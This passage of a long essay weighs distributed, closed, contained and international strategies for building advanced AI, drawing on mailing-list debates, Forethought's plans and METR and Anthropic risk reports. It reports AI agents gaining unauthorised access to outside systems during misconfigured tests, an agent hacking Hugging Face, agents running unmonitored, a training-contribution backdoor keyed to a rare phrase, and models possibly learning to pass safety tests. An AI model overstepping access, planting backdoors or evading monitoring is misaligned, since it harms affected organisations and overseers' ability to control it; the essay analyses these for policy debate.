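So far, Rogers has been closer to the truth about the nature of AI. The leading models are large neural networks, which Yudkowsky accused him of picturing, and the usual way of training them needs constant communication. But Rogers was too confident that slow links ruled out every plausible design. Independent owners trained Covenant-72B, a neural network, over the ordinary internet. This is roughly what John Marlow, another member of the list, had suggested to Rogers when he proposed linking a bunch of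 basement clusters together. Human engineers adapted the training method to slow links, much as Yudkowsky had expected a seed AI to adapt itself.

### Finding and paying the owners

Yudkowsky's imagined AI could seize computers, but a lawful project has to persuade people to lend theirs. Stephen Reed, a developer who planned to spread an AI called Texai over home computers, was working out how the machines could reach one another through home routers, which block most incoming connections. Mahoney told him the problem was economic, not technical. People could change their router settings, he said, but they needed a reason to make the effort, on top of downloading the program and learning to use it.

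Curiosity is enough to draw volunteers to some projects. In 1999 people were already lending their computers to crack codes and to search radio signals for alien civilisations. Leitl wanted them to work on programs that could mutate and evolve, but he admitted that the public found codes and aliens far more appealing. A news item from the Foresight Institute's *Coarse-Grained Agoric Computing* describes a plan by ProcessTree Network, an Australian company, to offer money instead, by paying part of its users' internet bills in return for their idle computing time.

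Using a computer's "idle" time costs its owner money. A home computer that draws an extra 100 watts day and night uses about 880 more kilowatt-hours a year, which costs around $130 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The owner of a cluster of data-centre chips gives up much more, because other customers would rent it. A distributed network must roughly match that rent to get the cluster, and a closed project can pay the same. So the better the hardware a distributed project needs, the less it gains from the internet's supply of spare machines.

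### Dividing and checking the work

Volunteer computing and open-source software are the usual evidence that strangers can cooperate on a large scale, but they work quite differently. One research team at the University of California, Berkeley, ran SETI@home, the search for alien signals. The team cut its recordings into pieces that computers could analyse independently, sent the same piece to more than one volunteer and compared the answers. Volunteers supplied computer time and had no say in the research.

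Open-source programmers supply skill and mostly choose their own tasks. A maintainer can read and test a proposed change before accepting it, and anyone who dislikes the maintainer's decisions can copy the code and start a rival version. Checking a change takes little work compared with writing it, at least when the change is small.

Training a model takes a great deal of machine time, like SETI@home, but the pieces of the work depend on one another. Contributions build on earlier ones, as in open-source software, but each is a long list of numbers that no maintainer can review by reading. Repeating the calculation is a reliable way to check a contribution if the method gives the same result every time, but repeating every calculation doubles the computing required.

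A network can instead repeat a random sample of the work. If it repeats 5 per cent and refuses to pay for anything faked that it finds, it catches a cheat one time in twenty. Cheating then stays profitable unless the fee, plus any deposit the cheat would forfeit, exceeds 20 times the cost of doing the work. Banning cheats adds to the penalty, but only if they cannot easily return under another name. Mahoney warned Reed about a similar trick, in which a malicious user inserts false data while impersonating someone with a good reputation.

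Another method is to test whether the model predicts text better once it includes a contribution. This takes less computation than repeating the work and rewards contributions that improve the model, but someone has to choose the test. A hostile participant could submit a change that passes the test but also trains the model to misbehave when a rare phrase appears in its input.

The work also has to be divided among the machines. Ed Porter, writing on an AGI mailing list in 2007, wanted each home computer to specialise, since one machine could hold only a small part of the system's knowledge. Ideally the specialities would be chosen automatically, but doing that well would take more bandwidth than the network had, so he proposed that people choose them at first. He expected success to depend on how many talented people joined and how easy the first version of the code was to work with. Daniel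 Burfoot had a more automatic scheme for the storage network he had proposed that year. Two machines would each try to compress a new picture, and the one that produced the shorter file would keep it. A machine that was good at compressing faces would receive more of them and get better at it.

Burfoot's rule works because the network already has the goal of making files shorter and can measure its progress in bits. The rule could not have redirected the network from compressing pictures to planning experiments. Someone has to choose the goal, and for a general AI that choice is most of the problem.

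### Rules in place of a manager

Defenders of distributed AI reply that a network can coordinate without an owner. In Mahoney's design, prices, reputations and a shared protocol replace a manager. Mahoney expected messages to reach the right specialist by several paths, so that nobody could block access to a subject by controlling a few machines. The web is a fair precedent, since millions of people built it without asking anyone's permission.

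A market coordinates scattered resources well when buyers can use each piece on its own. A program that answers questions about car repair is worth paying for even if nobody builds one for law. In the 2001 exchange, Robert Wasley made the related suggestion of dividing the problem among several intelligent systems with different roles, instead of stretching one AI across the internet. That avoids much of Rogers's objection, because each system can run on its own cluster.

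One participant's share of a training run is almost worthless without the rest. Before anyone is paid, someone has to choose the size of the model, the data and the rule for accepting contributions. Markets can still supply the machines, but the organizer needs a plan before knowing which machines to rent.

Even if nobody gives orders on a network, someone has to design its protocol. Mahoney wanted to settle his protocol before releasing any software because once people started using it, "we are stuck with it." He meant this as a reason to take care, but it also means that a few early programmers would have made decisions that millions of later users could hardly reverse.

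### Who runs a present-day network

Covenant-72B shows how these roles can fall to different people. The company Covenant AI led the project on Bittensor, a network that issues its own digital currency, TAO, and distributes it to "subnets", each of which organises a particular kind of AI work. Participants did not need approval, but the cost of eight data-centre chips kept most people out. According to Particle.news' *Covenant AI Quits Bittensor Over Centralization Claims as TAO Falls*, the team used more than 70 nodes.

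| Role | SETI@home | Open-source software | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the direction | The research team | Maintainers, unless others start a rival version | Covenant AI |
| Admits contributors | Anyone with a computer may join | Anyone may offer a change; maintainers decide | Anyone with suitable hardware may join |
| Pays | Nobody | Employers, or nobody | Bittensor, in TAO |

Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026. Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, called the network's governance "decentralization theatre", according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Unchained's *Covenant AI calls Bittensor decentralization theatre, exits network as TAO falls 15%* reports that Dare said Jacob Steeves, a Bittensor co-founder, still controlled the "triumvirate" that governs the network and made changes on his own. Dare also accused Steeves of stopping payments to Covenant's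 subnets, which were the team's income, and of selling large amounts of TAO to pressure the company. Steeves denied that he could suspend the payments or had forced Covenant out, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026).

If Dare is right, one person could stop payments to the network's best-known team. If Steeves is right, the rules protected the payments but gave the two sides no way to settle their dispute that both would accept. Companies have similar disputes, though it is usually clearer who can make the final decision.

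Covenant-72B was trained on machines with many owners, and participants could join and leave freely, but a company directed the project, so it does not meet the strict definition of decentralisation that Kryś and colleagues use. This central direction matters little to the claim that outsiders will catch up with a closed project, because a company directing other people's machines is as much a rival as a leaderless network would be. It matters more to anyone hoping to restrain outsiders, because a company with a known founder is easier to regulate than a protocol. It matters most to people who, like the P2P Foundation, want distributed AI so that no single organisation controls it.

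Participants can leave such a project more easily than a closed one because they own their machines and can lend them to someone else. Covenant AI also released the model's parameters under the Apache licence, which lets anyone use and modify them, so neither side had sole possession of the model after the quarrel. An engineer who leaves a closed laboratory has no right to take its model.

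## The case for a closed project and for containment

Defenders of a closed project value it mainly for the control it keeps over its staff and its model. Unlike an open network, a single organisation can recall its own model if it is dangerous, or make everyone wait while somebody tests it. How much safety this provides depends on what the organisation isolates and on what others build in the meantime.

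### A small team that finishes first

Yudkowsky chose a closed project after giving up two open ones. In September 2000 he wrote that he had dropped a plan to run an AI across the internet, and then a plan to develop one through an open-source industry, because there were "too many ways it could all go wrong". He wanted to win as quickly and simply as possible.

Yudkowsky was arguing with Alex Future Bokov, who favoured an "Earthweb", a network that would use markets and reputations to combine the judgments of people worldwide. Bokov thought an Earthweb would be easier to build than a superhuman AI, and friendly to human goals by definition. Yudkowsky answered that it would be only as friendly as it was smart. He did not trust any decision process whose only intelligent parts were humans, and he expected the first Earthweb to consist of six billion people shouting their prejudices. He preferred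 what he called the Sysop Scenario, in which a superintelligence would hold powers too great for any group of people, however kind.

This is a good answer to Bokov's "by definition", since crowds often choose badly, but it is a weaker argument for a small team, whose members are also human and have fewer colleagues to catch their mistakes. Yudkowsky accepted that people would have to rely on human intelligence until the AI existed.

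In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues trace the idea behind finishing first to I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that self-improving machines would quickly far surpass human intelligence. If Good was right, the first seed AI could become so powerful that later ones would hardly matter. A careful team would only have to finish first, since its AI could then deal with any careless rivals.

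The plan also didn't require anyone's permission. Yudkowsky distinguished strategies that require a majority, such as building a political movement, from local ones, which require only enough talent and money in one place. He thought a majority strategy could work for people who had decades to spare. In the 2013 conversation that Open Philanthropy published, he described a local strategy of finding people who could map the theoretical problems to be solved before a Friendly AI could be built, and raising enough money to pay them.

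### Keeping the methods secret

Secrecy seemed to help because a powerful AI would probably run just as well without its safety features. Anyone who obtained the full design could save time by leaving them out. A project could avoid this by publishing its theory of safe goals while withholding its methods for making machines more capable. This would explain how Yudkowsky could give up on open-source AI in 2000 and still publish *Creating Friendly AI* the following year.

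In practice the two kinds of knowledge are hard to separate. In 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, studied how much Anthropic's models were speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data. But before METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions freely. The precaution is reasonable if rivals would have used the evidence, but outsiders have to take METR's word for how close the company is to a dangerous threshold.

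Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards from judgments that others cannot examine. She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or taught them to do well on safety tests.

Secrecy also reduces the number of people who can find a mistake in the theory. Karnofsky quoted a comment by Wei Dai, a programmer known for his work in cryptography, who feared that somebody would prove an AI design safe and then discover that the proof, or its definition of safety, was wrong. Dai said this still happens in cryptography after decades of research into such proofs. Cryptographers find these errors largely because they publish their schemes for outsiders to attack. A secret Friendly AI project would have to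 find its errors without that help, and by its own account it might get only one attempt.

### From a head start to a halt

Yudkowsky no longer recommends that a careful team race to build the first superhuman AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, president of MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute), urge governments to halt large-scale development of general AI everywhere. They would consider exempting narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

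Their reason concerns how models are trained and has little to do with the internet. Nobody understands what the individual parameters of a modern model mean. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training can make a model competent but cannot specify its goals, so a superhuman model would almost certainly have a goal that conflicts with human survival. In their view, a careful team using these methods would cause the same disaster as a careless one. Yudkowsky now thinks that winning the race would not help, because the winner would not know what to do next.

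He has therefore moved from a local strategy to one that needs almost every government, although in 2001 he thought a worldwide agreement to give up AI was nearly impossible. The change makes sense if he has grown pessimistic about the technical problem faster than about politics. People who expect alignment methods to improve with practice can accept much of his description of current training and still value a head start, because it would give them time to practise.

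### An AI that only answers questions

Containment appeals to people who doubt that anyone can get an AI's goals right in advance. Its best-known form is the oracle, an AI that can only answer questions. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Oracle AI* credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg examined the idea at length in *Thinking inside the box* (2012).

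Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom thought an oracle was probably safer than an AI free to act. They argued that keeping an oracle contained and getting accurate answers from it is simpler than making an unrestricted AI safe in every situation, and that containment makes other safety measures easier to apply. They wanted physical limits on every oracle but did not think these were enough, and they called their survey of the remaining methods generally discouraging.

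One difficulty is that people ask an oracle questions to act on the answers. A chemist following a long recipe for a new drug may not understand every step, and a finance minister who adopts an oracle's budget gives it influence over a whole country. Human review is a useful check only when the reader can judge the answer, and the most valuable answers are often those that nobody could have worked out without the oracle.

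In 2012 Karnofsky proposed an alternative he considered safer, which he called a tool. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would calculate the best route in the same way and then drive there. As Karnofsky saw it, an oracle in the usual sense was an agent locked in a box, with aims of its own, while a tool had no aims and therefore no reason to mislead anyone. A sufficiently good tool could help researchers work out how to make an agent safe.

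Yudkowsky had argued that a powerful question-answerer would need goals to decide what to think about and which facts to gather. Karnofsky found this vague, because ordinary software works without goals. He accepted that some programmers might build agents to gain power or outrun their rivals, but he thought the defence against them should be security rather than a theory of friendliness. Developers now sell models that work as agents because customers would rather have a job done than be told how to do it, though Karnofsky's tool may still be the safer design.

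### What containment provides and what it costs

Containment gives a project time to test a new model. A laboratory that keeps the model away from the outside world can study it for months, retrain it or throw it away, and any mistakes damage only the laboratory. This partly answers Karnofsky's complaint that complex plans fail without testing, since the team can run experiments before it has to trust its theory.

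These benefits depend on working boundaries, and ordinary mistakes can make a boundary fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four security tests in which versions of Claude, the company's AI model, gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the tests connected to the open internet. A working boundary would have kept all four incidents inside the tests.

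Anthropic also took some time to find the incidents. It identified three after searching about 141,000 transcripts, then discovered that the search had missed some tests with internet access, one of which contained the fourth. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A laboratory that believes its tests are sealed has little reason to search on that scale, so a faulty boundary can be more dangerous than having no boundary.

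The most obvious drawback of containment is that it slows the work. Suppose an agent needs 500 actions to repair a large program and could finish in an hour. If a person must spend two minutes reviewing each action, the approvals alone take almost 17 hours. Requiring approval for only the riskiest actions is faster, but the laboratory has to know beforehand which ones they are.

A contained model also earns less. Containment limits the damage from a rare fault but makes the fault harder to find, because the model meets fewer real users, whose requests reveal faults that testers miss. If a model misbehaves once in 100,000 requests, 10,000 tests have about a 90 per cent chance of missing the problem. A million requests from the public would trigger it about ten times.

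Companies sometimes accept the delay. During a test in July 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the 21 August issue of X-Risk Daily's newsletter *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), OpenAI responded by slowing its development of new models while it overhauled its research and training systems. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour.

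### Stronger models kept inside

The leading laboratories already practise a partial form of isolation by holding back some of their best models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which describes its models as of 15 July, covers one known only as Model 2. Anthropic used it internally and considered it slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, its strongest named model at the time. In August, OpenAI paused parts of its work on a model called Astra after internal tests found significant progress in programming and cybersecurity, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (14 August 2026). The delay was short, and a later version of Astra is now among the strongest publicly available models.

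Not releasing a model keeps it from criminals and careless customers, but does much less to contain it, because the company's own staff use it for code, experiments and the training of its successors. Anthropic considers this internal use the more likely source of catastrophe, at least for misalignment that it already knows about or that appears only in particular situations. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The company therefore monitors its models' internal work and restricts what some of them can access. These measures have gaps. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses an instance in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions.

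Laboratories also face pressure to release what they have built. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that delaying an earlier Mythos model was one of the decisions that cost the company money for the sake of safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the public reply in which he made this point to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. Calvin had complained that Anthropic's revised safety policy dropped its promise to slow or stop, whatever others did, if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. His broader strategy is a "race to the top", in which a responsible company raises standards for the whole industry, and he believes this works far better if the company is at the frontier.

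Like the Singularity Institute in its early plan, Amodei wants careful people to be in front. But the institute hoped to win once and end the race, while Amodei needs to stay near the front for as long as the race lasts. Every month Anthropic spends testing an unreleased model makes that harder, so his strategy limits how much the company can isolate its work.

### Risk that was low because ability was limited

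In its *Risk Report*, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. It had previously rated this risk "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). According to the same post, the company went eleven months without noticing a gap in one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion of that conclusion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of its safeguards or its success in training good behaviour. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk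 if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could veto publication but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during the company's review.

The reason for the low rating matters for containment. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model to be capable of causing one, to have bad aims, and to get past the safeguards. If the chances are 1 per cent, 20 per cent and 50 per cent, each given the conditions before it, the overall risk is 0.1 per cent. If the next model has a 50 per cent chance of being capable enough and the other chances stay the same, the risk rises to 5 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show that a laboratory could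 have an excellent record with weak models even if its safeguards contributed very little, so such a record is poor evidence that containment will work with strong ones.

Showing that a model has limited ability is also becoming harder. In June METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve. METR could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities with these tasks. It still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success. In November, METR had much fuller access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought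 it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A laboratory that plans to rely on containment later would need to show that its safeguards hold against a model capable of serious harm. It would need to do so before using such a model widely inside the company, when the only direct evidence comes from weaker models. Anthropic lists as one limitation of its assessment that relevant abilities could change suddenly with scale.

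### Systems that nobody has contained

Muehlhauser and Bostrom pointed out that even perfect containment protects the world from only one system. This is the main weakness of containment as a strategy.

Suppose ten projects each have an independent 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. If one project contains its system well enough to cut its own chance to 2 per cent, the combined chance falls only to 87 per cent. With two projects instead of ten, the same improvement cuts the combined chance from 36 to 22 per cent. Containment by one project therefore reduces the combined chance more when there are fewer projects, and most when there is only one.

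A contained AI could still help indirectly. Its owners might use it to solve the problem of safe goals and publish the solution, as Karnofsky hoped somebody would do with a tool. They might use it to find and repair weaknesses in other people's computers, or to produce evidence that persuades governments to act. For any of this to work, the contained system would have to be good enough to do the research, trustworthy enough for its owners to use the results, and far enough ahead of its rivals to finish in time.

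An oracle might be very useful if one organisation had it to itself for six months, but if ten competing organisations had the same oracle, disaster would follow as soon as one of them loosened the controls. This makes containment awkward to defend in public, because the full plan is to contain the system and then use it to change what everyone else does, which amounts to asking the world to trust one small group with its future.

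### One project for several countries

An international project would try to reduce the number of AGI builders to one without putting a single company or country in control. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, sets out one such plan in unusual detail. Forethought wants the project to have at least a short monopoly on AGI, so that it can slow down or pause at dangerous moments without being overtaken. Forethought thinks being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable.

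The project's founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, together with countries essential to making advanced chips, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more existing companies to do the work. The model for this arrangement is Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964.

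| | Intelsat under its 1964 agreements | Forethought's AGI project |
|---|---|---|
| US share of votes | 60.1 per cent at first, never below 50.5 | 52 per cent |
| Important decisions | US votes plus 12.5 per cent from others | Two-thirds of votes and two-thirds of founders |
| Who builds the technology | Competing contractors | One or more AI companies under contract |
| Rival systems | Regional systems not allowed | No frontier training outside the project |

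Under Forethought's rules, the United States could decide ordinary questions alone. It would need two-thirds of the votes to release a model's parameters or deploy a new system, nearly 15 percentage points more than it would hold. The other founders would together have 15 per cent, so if countries held all the shares, the United States would need support from almost all of them, or some votes from countries that joined later.

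Much of the plan's isolation protects the partners from one another. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut them down. Each founder would also hold an encrypted part of the model, and at least two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could combine the parts. Forethought includes these measures in case the United States tries to take full control once AGI exists.

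To stay decisively ahead, the proposed project would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. Forethought admits that this would bring AGI sooner, but considers the ability to pause and resume development worth it. Supporters of a halt would find this hard to accept. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody knows how to make such a system safe, so in their view researchers could not put the pauses to good use, and the pauses would not justify faster progress.

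Forethought is tentative about an international project because it worries that the project would be bureaucratic, might fall behind its competitors, would have more participants and so find secrets harder to keep, and would concentrate too much power. The main alternatives also have problems, since private companies would probably race and a purely American project would have fewer checks on its power.

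Intelsat is encouraging up to a point. Its satellites covered every continent within five years, and it kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. But European governments joined partly because they could not build a rival system. They had considered threatening to build one, but gave up the idea when they saw how far behind their technology was. A country with capable AI laboratories of its own would have less reason to accept American terms.

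American control also faded. New agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the US vote at 40 per cent and gave members a procedure for setting up separate systems. Domestic satellites began to compete with Intelsat in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s. In the 1990s Intelsat lost its ordinary telephone traffic to fibre-optic cables, which its rules on satellites did not cover. An AGI project that kept its monopoly by controlling the largest training runs would be similarly vulnerable if somebody found a method that needed far less computing.

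## The case for making open development safe

Some AI researchers expect outsiders to build advanced AI whatever a closed project does. Others think a closed project would be dangerous even if it kept its monopoly, because it would give a few people power over everyone else. Either view can be a reason to build safety into open development, but "open" can mean two things. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted anyone to be able to read an AI's design, even if only a few institutions could afford to run it. Ben Goertzel wants the AI itself to run on machines all over the world, with no central owner.

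### Better odds without a guarantee

In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) doubted that anyone could guarantee the behaviour of a mind far more intelligent than people, and thought designers could only improve the odds that it would be friendly. Four of their nine proposals concern the AI's design and the research around it, such as giving it stable goals and teaching it ethics in stages. The other five affect how widely people share the AI and its development.

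| Proposal | Reason |
|---|---|
| Keep early self-improvement slow, with many people involved | An AI that consults others while rewriting itself is less likely to change in ways nobody wanted |
| Connect the AI closely to the internet and its users | Many people can teach it ethics at once, and it can learn what they value |
| Build online tools that help people with opposing views agree | The AI needs goals that most people accept, and quick exchanges among like-minded people will not produce them |
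| Create a community of AIs with similar ethics | If one starts to behave badly, the others can correct it |
| Develop advanced AI sooner | Cruder tools make progress slower, so research on ethics can keep up |

Goertzel and Pitt noted that their advice on self-improvement is almost the opposite of containment, since they wanted people to have plenty of contact with the AI in order to influence it. Contact probably helps while people can still tell when the AI is going wrong. It becomes riskier once the AI understands them better than they understand it.

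Goertzel and Pitt admitted that the community of AIs gives no protection if one member suddenly becomes far more powerful while its ethics change. They hoped the others would still control enough resources to respond in time, but Goertzel expects events to move quickly. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a debate with Liron Shapira, he said that a human-level AGI could revise its own code and build new hardware for itself, which would speed up further progress. Mutual correction also works best when AIs can read one another's thoughts, which is easier if they store knowledge as explicit logic. Today's leading models don't store knowledge this way, so they would have to judge one another mostly by behaviour.

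The advice to start early is now largely out of date. Goertzel and Pitt wanted ethical research to mature before careless developers had enough computing power to rush ahead, and companies now have that power.

Goertzel and Pitt argued that open code attracts more criticism than private code, and that outside theorists can find flaws only in a design they can read. They also thought secrecy gave poor protection, since outsiders might seize a closed project by force, corrupt its leaders or recruit one of its members. Terrorists could copy an open project, but Goertzel and Pitt observed that terrorist groups make little use of the dangerous knowledge already in print, apparently because their members seldom have the skill to turn it into working systems. They admitted that nobody could measure how much safety this provides. An AI that can do engineering would supply some of the missing skill,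 so the past behavior of these groups may not predict what they would do with one.

### A design that anyone can inspect

In *Open Source AI*, Hibbard begins with the risk of corruption. He argues that the people who design superhuman AI act on behalf of all humanity, much as a company's managers act for its shareholders. They may serve themselves instead, and the usual protection is to make their decisions public. Publication also helps to find honest mistakes. Hibbard wanted any proof of friendliness published too, since it might contain the kind of error that Wei Dai feared.

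He rejected the comparison with nuclear weapons, whose details governments keep secret. Rulers who used such weapons would destroy much of their own wealth and lose their legitimacy. Rulers with a superhuman AI could use it to enrich themselves and to stop anyone else from building one. This is a good reason to fear a secret project, though it does not show that publishing the design would be safe.

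*A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2016) uses Volkswagen as an example of what secrecy hides. The company could misdescribe its emissions software because the code was a trade secret. An engineer who read the code could have found the deception. Engineers can learn much less from reading a neural network's parameters, so open AI would also need published training data, test results and records of use.

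Hibbard expected governments to deal with malicious builders. His 2003 *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* faulted the Singularity Institute for neglecting politics. He later asked whether the institute intended its AI to take control of the world before governments could react, which is roughly what the plan to finish first required. He preferred to publish the design and rely on democratic governments, which had more resources, to win the race and stop dangerous projects.

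Hibbard was confident because he believed that progress would be gradual and hardware scarce. By 2016 he was arguing that the first human-level AI would need computing power available to only a few institutions, so governments could find secret projects. He cited Matt Mahoney's point that an AI also needs knowledge, which takes time to gather. Mahoney wanted a market of small specialists, but Hibbard expected a few large AIs whose early profits would keep them ahead.

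If Goertzel is right that advanced AI will run on ordinary machines, the governments in Hibbard's proposal would lose their best way of finding secret projects, and nobody could take back the published design.

### Many AIs that check one another

In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann of the Foresight Institute start from the idea that civilisation is already a superintelligence. It combines people, companies and machines, and can solve far more problems than any individual. It has no single goal. People mostly cooperate when each expects to benefit, so civilisation tends, imperfectly, to change in ways that help some people without harming others. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann want many AIs with different owners to join this system, with none able to dominate it.

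Peterson and colleagues call a single ruling AI a benevolent dictator at best. They draw on the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought political theory had wasted centuries asking who should rule instead of whether there had to be a single ruler. Their model is the United States Constitution, whose framers tried to prevent tyranny and did not expect to create an ideal government. Checks and balances make a government slower, and Peterson and colleagues accept that they would slow AI too.

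Some argue that if people can control the first powerful AI well enough to give it the right goals, they can also stop it from taking over and share the technology among many parties. But each party would still need an AI that did what its owner wanted. If nobody knows how to build one, sharing the technology creates many uncontrolled AIs, which might keep one another in check without protecting people.

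Peterson and colleagues themselves set two demanding conditions. First, computers must be secure enough to hold AIs to the rules, since others would learn to build AGI even if the first one stayed in a perfect box. They think most of the necessary security methods have existed since the 1960s and 1970s, but that an extra cost of 3 per cent is enough to make wide adoption very unlikely. Second, people must have something to trade, because once machines outperform all human labour, a person without capital has little influence in a system of voluntary exchange. They therefore suggest giving everyone an equal, tradable share of the unclaimed resources of space.

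A more direct way to prevent domination would be to keep people as intelligent as the machines. Cortese (2014), in *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, proposed that a self-improving AI should have to raise human intelligence to its own level before improving itself again. He conceded that software is easier to modify than a brain. The AI would therefore spend most of its time waiting for medical advances, and a rival without the rule would soon pass it.

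### A network that is hard to copy

In his 2026 essays, Goertzel no longer treats openness as inherently safe or unsafe. He thinks its safety depends on seven conditions, which he calls hinges, and he designed his own network with them in mind.

| Hinge | Question | Goertzel's answer for his network |
|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint | Does advanced AI need giant data centres? | No |
| Observability | Can people see what it is doing? | Yes, because much of its reasoning is readable logic |
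| Takeoff | How suddenly will it improve itself? | Nobody knows, but people could follow the steps |
| Forkability | Can someone run a copy alone? | Only a much weaker one |
| Lead-scaling | Does the whole network stay ahead of a copy? | Yes, as more people join |
| Offence–defence | Does an early advantage help attackers or defenders more? | It depends on the field, and biology is the worst case |
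| Stewardship | Are the people in charge competent and well-meaning? | Participants would share control under agreed limits |

Most of these answers are predictions. Goertzel's team is still building the network, which would combine a blockchain called ASI:Chain with Hyperon, an AI design that mixes neural networks with logic and evolving programs.

He has worked most on forkability, the ease with which someone can take a copy and give it new goals. His solution uses secret sharing. For example, someone could hide the number 7 by giving three people the numbers 52, 81 and 74, which add up to 207, and agreeing with them that only the last two digits of the sum count. If the first two numbers are random, no two of the three people can learn anything about the secret by combining their numbers. A related technique, secure multiparty computation, lets the holders calculate with their shares and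 reveal only the result.

Goertzel would protect his system's inference control in this way. Inference control chooses the next step of reasoning, and he considers it the hardest part of logical AI. The network would reveal one step at a time, and no machine would hold the whole controller, so a thief who broke into a single machine would find nothing worth running. Goertzel would use encrypted calculation only for the most valuable choices, because it is slow. Forethought's plan for an international project also divides a model among several holders, but those holders can agree to reassemble it.

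He names several gaps in the scheme. An attacker could watch the network's answers for long enough to train an imitation, or invent enough fake participants to outvote the real ones. Authorised participants could ask for something harmful. The protection would also be weakest at the start, before the network had learned much worth hiding.

The scheme also has a political drawback. Leaving Goertzel's network would be harder than leaving an open-source project, because people who left would lose access to most of its intelligence. Whoever controlled its voting rules would have some of the power of a closed laboratory, and Goertzel admits that he has not worked out how to stop wealthy participants from taking control of those rules.

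### Asking poorer countries to wait

Goertzel objects to a pause partly on grounds of fairness. When Anthropic called for an option to pause frontier development, it compared the necessary agreements to arms-control treaties. Goertzel replies that nuclear weapons do not make countries richer. In his view, the rich and militarily powerful United States would be asking poorer countries to give up AI development that was visibly improving their lives and strengthening their armies.

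Goertzel's objection is strongest against a ban on all AI development. Anthropic's proposal covers only well-resourced laboratories, and few poor countries have any. People there could keep using existing models but would have to wait for better ones. Goertzel also fears that the period between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence will be hard on the developing world. Rich countries may support workers whose jobs disappear, but he asks who would do so in the Central African Republic. If he is right, a pause would delay gains for people in poor countries but could also protect some of them.

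### Who gets to decide

Hibbard has long considered the social and political dangers of AI more serious than the technical ones, as he notes in *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, a list of his writings. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, makes a similar case about today's industry. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons or attack computers, but he thinks this fear has led people to let a handful of companies decide who may work at the frontier and what they may study.

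Konwinski's example is a 2026 policy under which Anthropic's product could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing models. Researchers complained, and Anthropic reversed the policy. Konwinski objected that the company had assumed "the decision was theirs to make". He also thinks secrecy makes AI less safe, since medicine and aviation improved when people could openly challenge mistakes.

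Konwinski proposes a research commons in which universities, companies and public funders would give independent scientists frontier-scale computing power. He does not want "openness at all costs", and he concedes that the commons could not match the largest laboratories' budgets. Its scientists could still find errors that those laboratories missed, but they could not stop a laboratory that was ahead of them, and somebody would have to choose which scientists to admit. His argument supports having several strong institutions, but gives little support to a network that anyone may join.

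### Many chances or a single point of failure

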